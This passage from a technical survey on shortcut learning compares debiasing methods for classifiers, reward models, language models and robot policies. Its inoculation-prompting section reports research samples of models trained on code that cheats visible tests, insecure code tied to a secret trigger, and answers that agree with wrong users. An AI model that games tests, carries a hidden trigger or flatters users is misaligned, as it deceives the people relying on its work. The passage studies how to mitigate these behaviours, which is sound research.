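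Most of the studies used information about the shortcut to choose their settings. Clark and colleagues tuned on development data from the same distribution as their out-of-distribution tests, although they used one loss weight throughout. Liu and colleagues used validation examples with group labels. The next table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the settings by ordinary validation accuracy instead.

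| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All four scores in the "average" columns are below those of ordinary training with tuned settings (72.6% and 47.2%). The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. But someone has to know what the shortcut is to label even these. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) points out that a related method has the same difficulty with its first model's weight decay.

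Utama and colleagues offer a rule that needs only training data. They choose the number of examples and epochs so that the shallow model is right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen and assigns a confidence above 0.9 to over 90% of its predictions. The rule worked on three tasks, but the accuracy range is a guess about how accurate a model can be using shortcuts alone. Requiring high confidence also conflicts with Xiong and colleagues' finding that an over-confident bias-only model removes too much.

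*Debiasing NLP Models Without Demographic Information* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) uses another rule, giving less weight to examples where it is easy to predict whether the main model will be right. An auxiliary model makes this prediction from the main model's internal features, and a debiased focal loss applies the weighting. Orgad and Belinkov choose the strongest correction that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. In sentiment analysis with BERT, this reduced the gap in true positive rates between two dialect groups from 0.267 to 0.221, while using the dialect labels reduced it to 0.124. With DeBERTa, a newer model, the gap did not shrink unless they tuned on labelled validation data.

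### When to name the shortcut and when to use a weak learner

Naming the shortcut is better when the developer can isolate the cue, as with a hypothesis or a question type. Given only that cue, a bias-only model of any size can't learn the rest of the task. Naming is also safer when the labels are noisy or when some legitimate evidence is easy to learn, and it lets the developer state which shortcut the training addressed.

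A weak learner makes more sense for a new dataset that nobody has analysed, especially if it may contain several shortcuts. The task should be clearly harder than any likely shortcut, the labels should be fairly clean, and the data must contain some counterexamples. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), a method for images, still depends on these conditions because it uses a deliberately biased model and treats every training example that model gets wrong as a counterexample.

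Developers can also combine a list of suspected shortcuts with the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn. *DBR* (2025), a method for language understanding, trains a one-layer network on a small dataset and shows it only suspected shortcut words. Limiting the input keeps out much of the legitimate evidence that a weak learner might otherwise pick up, but it also keeps out any shortcut that doesn't depend on those words. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular shortcut can first train a weak learner and examine its confident errors, as Sanh and colleagues did, then build a narrower bias-only model for the cues that look illegitimate.

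## How shortcuts are specified for current large models

Language models, reward models and robot policies now start from pretrained networks that already encode much about language and the world. A developer can therefore specify a shortcut in ways that would not have worked for a small classifier, such as describing it in a sentence. The typical shortcuts have also changed, and include giving long answers, agreeing with the user, writing code that passes only the visible tests, and relying on camera angles.

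### A bias-only model for answer length

A reward model scores answers as people would, and developers use its scores to train a chat model or to choose among its answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability it gives to A being the preferred answer is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often, so length becomes a shortcut, and a chat model trained on the scores becomes wordy.

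Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied a product of experts to this problem, combining a bias-only model of 560 million parameters with a main model of 7 billion. With two answers to choose from, this amounts to adding the two models' scores. Their own formula multiplies the scores, which is hard to interpret because scores can be negative. The bias-only model read the whole answer, with random noise added to the word vectors to blur the meaning. It never received the length as a number, so the method relies on the assumption that length is easy to learn.

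One chat model's answers were about 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model, and human raters slightly preferred them (57.5%, counting ties as half). But the bias-only model probably learned more than length. At each of four sizes, it picked the preferred answer almost as often as the main model did (66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size), while always picking the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time on similar data.

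Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, restrict the input properly. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that sees only an answer's length and learns to predict the reward model's score. The two then take turns training, eight steps at a time. The small network maximises the correlation between its prediction and the score, while the reward model minimises

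preference loss + |correlation between its score and the small network's prediction|.

This bias-only model learns from the reward model's scores rather than from the labels, as a classic one would, so it captures the bias the reward model actually has. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token, the simplest remedy, would over-correct long answers.

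The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that people preferred.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted length | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
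| Gemma2-9B, fixed length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted length | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Fitting the length nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of pair while barely reducing overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they chose their settings. They also concede that people may prefer longer answers when these contain more detail, but the loss pushes the correlation between reward and length towards zero. The preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, so even a reward model that always agreed with people would probably show some correlation with length.

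Other cues are just as easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text, as well as length in characters.

Specifying length as a shortcut to avoid can backfire, even though length is a real shortcut. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, so a length penalty would make them worse.

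The side effects can also be large. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, the strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether the answer was correct. They attribute the change in confidence to the length penalty discouraging hedging. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the reward models were already biased against hedging, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

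A correction can also look successful because of how length bias is measured. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published calibration method that removes the overall relation between length and reward. On one set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation across all pooled answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chat model needs the best answer to one prompt, and among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models favoured shorter ones after calibration. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original.

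### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer specifies the shortcut in words. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out at test time. Two groups developed the idea independently. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mostly used small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mostly used GPT-4.1.

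Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. As with a classifier's labels, training pushes the model towards each word in the data with a strength of one minus the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction and 95% of the time when told to speak Spanish. Training on Spanish answers then pushes it towards Spanish with a strength of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instructed model therefore acts much like a bias-only model, which also shrinks the gradient on whatever it can already predict.

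In one test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. An ordinarily fine-tuned model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model never answered in Spanish. Here the developer has to know which examples to mark, but in most of the other tests every example got the same instruction.

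Wichers and colleagues tested a classic shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which all reviews that mentioned ambiance were rated 3 or 4 and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relation. One of their instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the shortcut, and specific instructions worked better than vague ones. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

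A classic bias-only model would work poorly with this data. Given only the ambiance tag, it would rule out low ratings for every review with the tag and high ratings for all the others. In a product of experts, the main model would then learn to distinguish reviews only within each range, not to tell good reviews from bad ones. Inoculation can still work because Llama could already judge reviews, so fine-tuning only had to preserve that ability.

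The same advantage appears in a coding test where every training answer was a cheat that passed only the visible test case. With two of the four instructions, a Qwen model trained on these answers solved more problems properly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the cheats how to follow instructions and write valid code.

The description can be imprecise, but it has to mention the relevant feature of the training data. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that appeared only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction that described bad behaviour after "an unusual token" gave good protection without naming the trigger. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less effective. In a related test on insecure code without a trigger, a placebo instruction that described a coding assistant but not its faults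 did not help.

Small changes in wording can also matter. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

A developer without out-of-distribution data therefore needs another way to choose the wording. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying each instruction on the model before fine-tuning and keeping the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the coding test, the rule did not help choose an instruction for the Qwen model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Wichers and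 colleagues do not seem to have relied on the rule for their main results, which show the best and worst instructions as judged on the final tests.

Inoculated models can still misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that some ordinary-looking system prompts about writing code could bring out broad misbehaviour in one. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they examined more willing to misbehave on request. Inoculation can also affect traits that the instruction doesn't mention. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, an instruction about Spanish also made it learn less of the habit of writing in capitals, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

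Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. Tan and colleagues cite parallel work by Azarbal and colleagues, who found that similar prompts can reduce the exploitation of flawed goals in reinforcement learning.

### Removing a concept's direction from the activations

A developer with access to a model's internals can specify a shortcut as a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each input. Fein and colleagues find the direction from contrasting examples. For length, they took correct answers to maths problems and had a language model write a longer version of each, which raised the average from 171 to 477 words. The direction p is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, scaled to length 1. They then replace each activation h with

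h − α · (p · h) · p.

At α = 1, this removes everything the activation contains along that direction.

If the final score is a sum of the activations h weighted by w, the correction subtracts α(w · p)(p · h) from it. The sign of w · p determines whether this lowers or raises the scores of long answers, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the model biased towards long answers, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 in one biased against them. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

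The method fails when the direction also carries something useful. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The models then favoured the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this rate without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses.

Fein and colleagues fixed α at 1 except in a test of whether the reward models' preference for confident answers matched their accuracy. In that test, the best value varied by model. For one model, α = 1 raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 brought it to nearly zero. For another, α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. They compared these values on the evaluation questions, and a developer without such questions would have had to guess α. They also built a new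 length direction for a test on open-ended prompts, using other prompts from the same benchmark.

These corrections come after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Fein and colleagues describe it as using directions from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can often interpret, to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. Once a direction is removed, fine-tuning can't rely on it to reduce the loss and has to fit the data in some other way. A direction that mixes a shortcut with legitimate evidence would presumably cause the same problem here as it did for agreement.

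### Visual cues in robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) trained such models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The angle always identifies the task, so a model can succeed in training without using the instruction. At test time, the paper paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle.

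Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to tell from the visual features alone which task the robot is doing. The classifier learns in the usual way, but the part of the network that produces the visual features receives its gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the classifier fail. The total loss is

action loss + w · classifier loss.

The classifier is in effect a partial-input model, like a hypothesis-only model in NLI. The developer has to decide that the images shouldn't reveal the task and supply a task label for each demonstration, but doesn't have to name the camera angle.

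In the table, a trial is "crossed" when the camera angle belongs to the other task. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted that other task. Values before the arrows are for ordinary training, and values after them are for task scrubbing.

| Model | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
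| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs but left a shortcut rate of about 90% in the third, a difference the averages don't show. SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed most crossed trials, so a low shortcut rate alone doesn't make a policy robust. On a physical robot, where the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both gave away the task, scrubbing raised a SmolVLA variant's success on crossed trials from 0% to 100%. That result comes from one training run per condition.

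The cue remained in the network, as it did in the NLI models that Mendelson and Belinkov probed. A classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues think scrubbing works because the visual signal keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction more reliable. Penalising attention to the images was less effective, leaving π0 with a 68% shortcut rate and 3% success on crossed trials.

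Gerigk and colleagues did not test cases where the images legitimately determine the task, such as when a robot must clear whatever is on the table. Scrubbing would then work against evidence the policy needs. It sometimes lowered performance in their own tests, too. In a second simulator, where the background colour revealed the task, π0.5's success on the training pairs fell from 97% to 57%.

Gerigk and colleagues also had to set the strength w separately for each model and setting, with values from 0.175 to 12. They chose each value by its success on crossed trials, so these results don't show what a developer could achieve without such trials. The researchers say that no one has yet found a reliable rule for choosing w from in-distribution data alone.

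One of their measurements might help. They took images from the training data, swapped the instructions, and checked whether the model's internal state was closer to its usual state for the instructed task or for the task associated with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this measure correlated strongly with the shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83), and it needed no robot trials.

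### Editing the cue at test time

Swapping an instruction is a simple counterfactual edit. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use such edits to correct a model's answers without retraining it. The developer lists the possible values of the cue, has an editor produce a version of the input with each value, and averages the model's predictions:

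prediction = sum over values s of weight(s) · model(input with the cue set to s).

One task is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is a sentence at the end in which the user says the solution is correct, incorrect, or that they are unsure. Another task is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the cue is the person's gender. A simple program can replace the user's sentence, but changing the gender requires a language model that edits only names and pronouns.

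They assume, like many of the studies above, that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Changing the cue to s then shifts the log-odds of the prediction by the same amount for every input:

λ(s) = log [ p(s | correct) / p(s | incorrect) ].

In the training data for the maths task, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect". The rest were split equally between the other two opinions. If the content of one solution makes it 60% likely to be correct and the content of another makes it 40% likely, an ideal model trained on this data would give the following probabilities that each is correct.

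| Opinion in the prompt | First solution (60%) | Second solution (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7% | 3% |
| "Correct" | 97% | 93% |
| "Unsure" | 97% | 93% |
| Average with equal weights | 67% | 63% |
| Average with the best weights | 60% | 40% |

Equal weights distort the probabilities but keep the two solutions in the right order. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights preserve this order. The best weights are the probabilities of each opinion given the solution's content. These depend on the training data, but the developer can sometimes estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text.

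The example also shows that a developer could easily choose a bad neutral value. In this training data, "unsure" is as strong a sign of a correct solution as "correct" is, even though it sounds neutral. In the experiments, replacing every opinion with "unsure" worked as well as equal weights for ranking solutions, but its average calibration error was about three times as large (0.447 against 0.153).

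Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on this data and reversed the relation between opinion and correctness in the test data. The table gives AUC averaged over the models, where 0.5 is chance. Their selection method uses the estimated weights if three checks on the model's outputs pass, and equal weights otherwise.

| | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
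| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Selection method | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Model fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

These models learned to predict the whole text. When they learned to predict only the label, the selection method reached 0.676 on maths, well below the 0.791 from balanced data. The method also raised AUC on maths from 0.113 to 0.609 in models without fine-tuning.

Matton and colleagues fixed the selection thresholds before running the checks on any experiment, so the thresholds were not tuned to the results. The checks use a batch of unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, which a developer might not have before deployment. Equal weights can be used without this data.

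If the developer names a cue that the model doesn't use, the edits barely change the predictions, so the mistake is harmless and easy to notice. If the cue is part of the real evidence, averaging over its values discards that evidence, and a large shift in the predictions would look just like one caused by a strong shortcut. A cue missing from the list keeps its full effect, and by the earlier rule for partial coverage, the model can do worse on some groups of inputs.

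### Compared with a classic bias-only model

| Method | What the developer supplies | What chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Classic bias-only model | Features or part of the input that isolate the cue | Often the challenge set |
| Fitted length (Zhao and colleagues) | A way to count length | Not explained |
| Inoculation prompting (Wichers and colleagues) | A description in words | Best and worst instructions shown by test result, with a rule that needs no such test |
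| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | Contrasting examples and access to activations | Mostly a fixed strength, but several strengths compared on the evaluation questions for confidence |
| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | Task labels and a suspect part of the input | Success on out-of-distribution trials |
| Test-time edits (Matton and colleagues) | The cue's possible values and an editor | Thresholds fixed in advance, then checks on unlabelled test inputs |

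With the newer methods, developers still have to suspect the right shortcut, although a language model can propose candidates, as described earlier. The methods mainly reduce the work of specifying the shortcut, since writing a sentence takes much less work than building a bias-only model. But a sentence is harder to check. A developer can test directly whether an overlap classifier ignores word order, while no comparable test shows exactly how a model interprets "Behave as if the above solution is correct".

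The newer methods also handle a cue that is always right in training better than a product of experts does. Inoculation and task scrubbing both worked on such data, but they depended on a second source of information. The language model could already judge reviews, and the robot's instructions identified the task as reliably as the camera angle did. A model learning an unfamiliar task from examples with a perfect shortcut has no such source.
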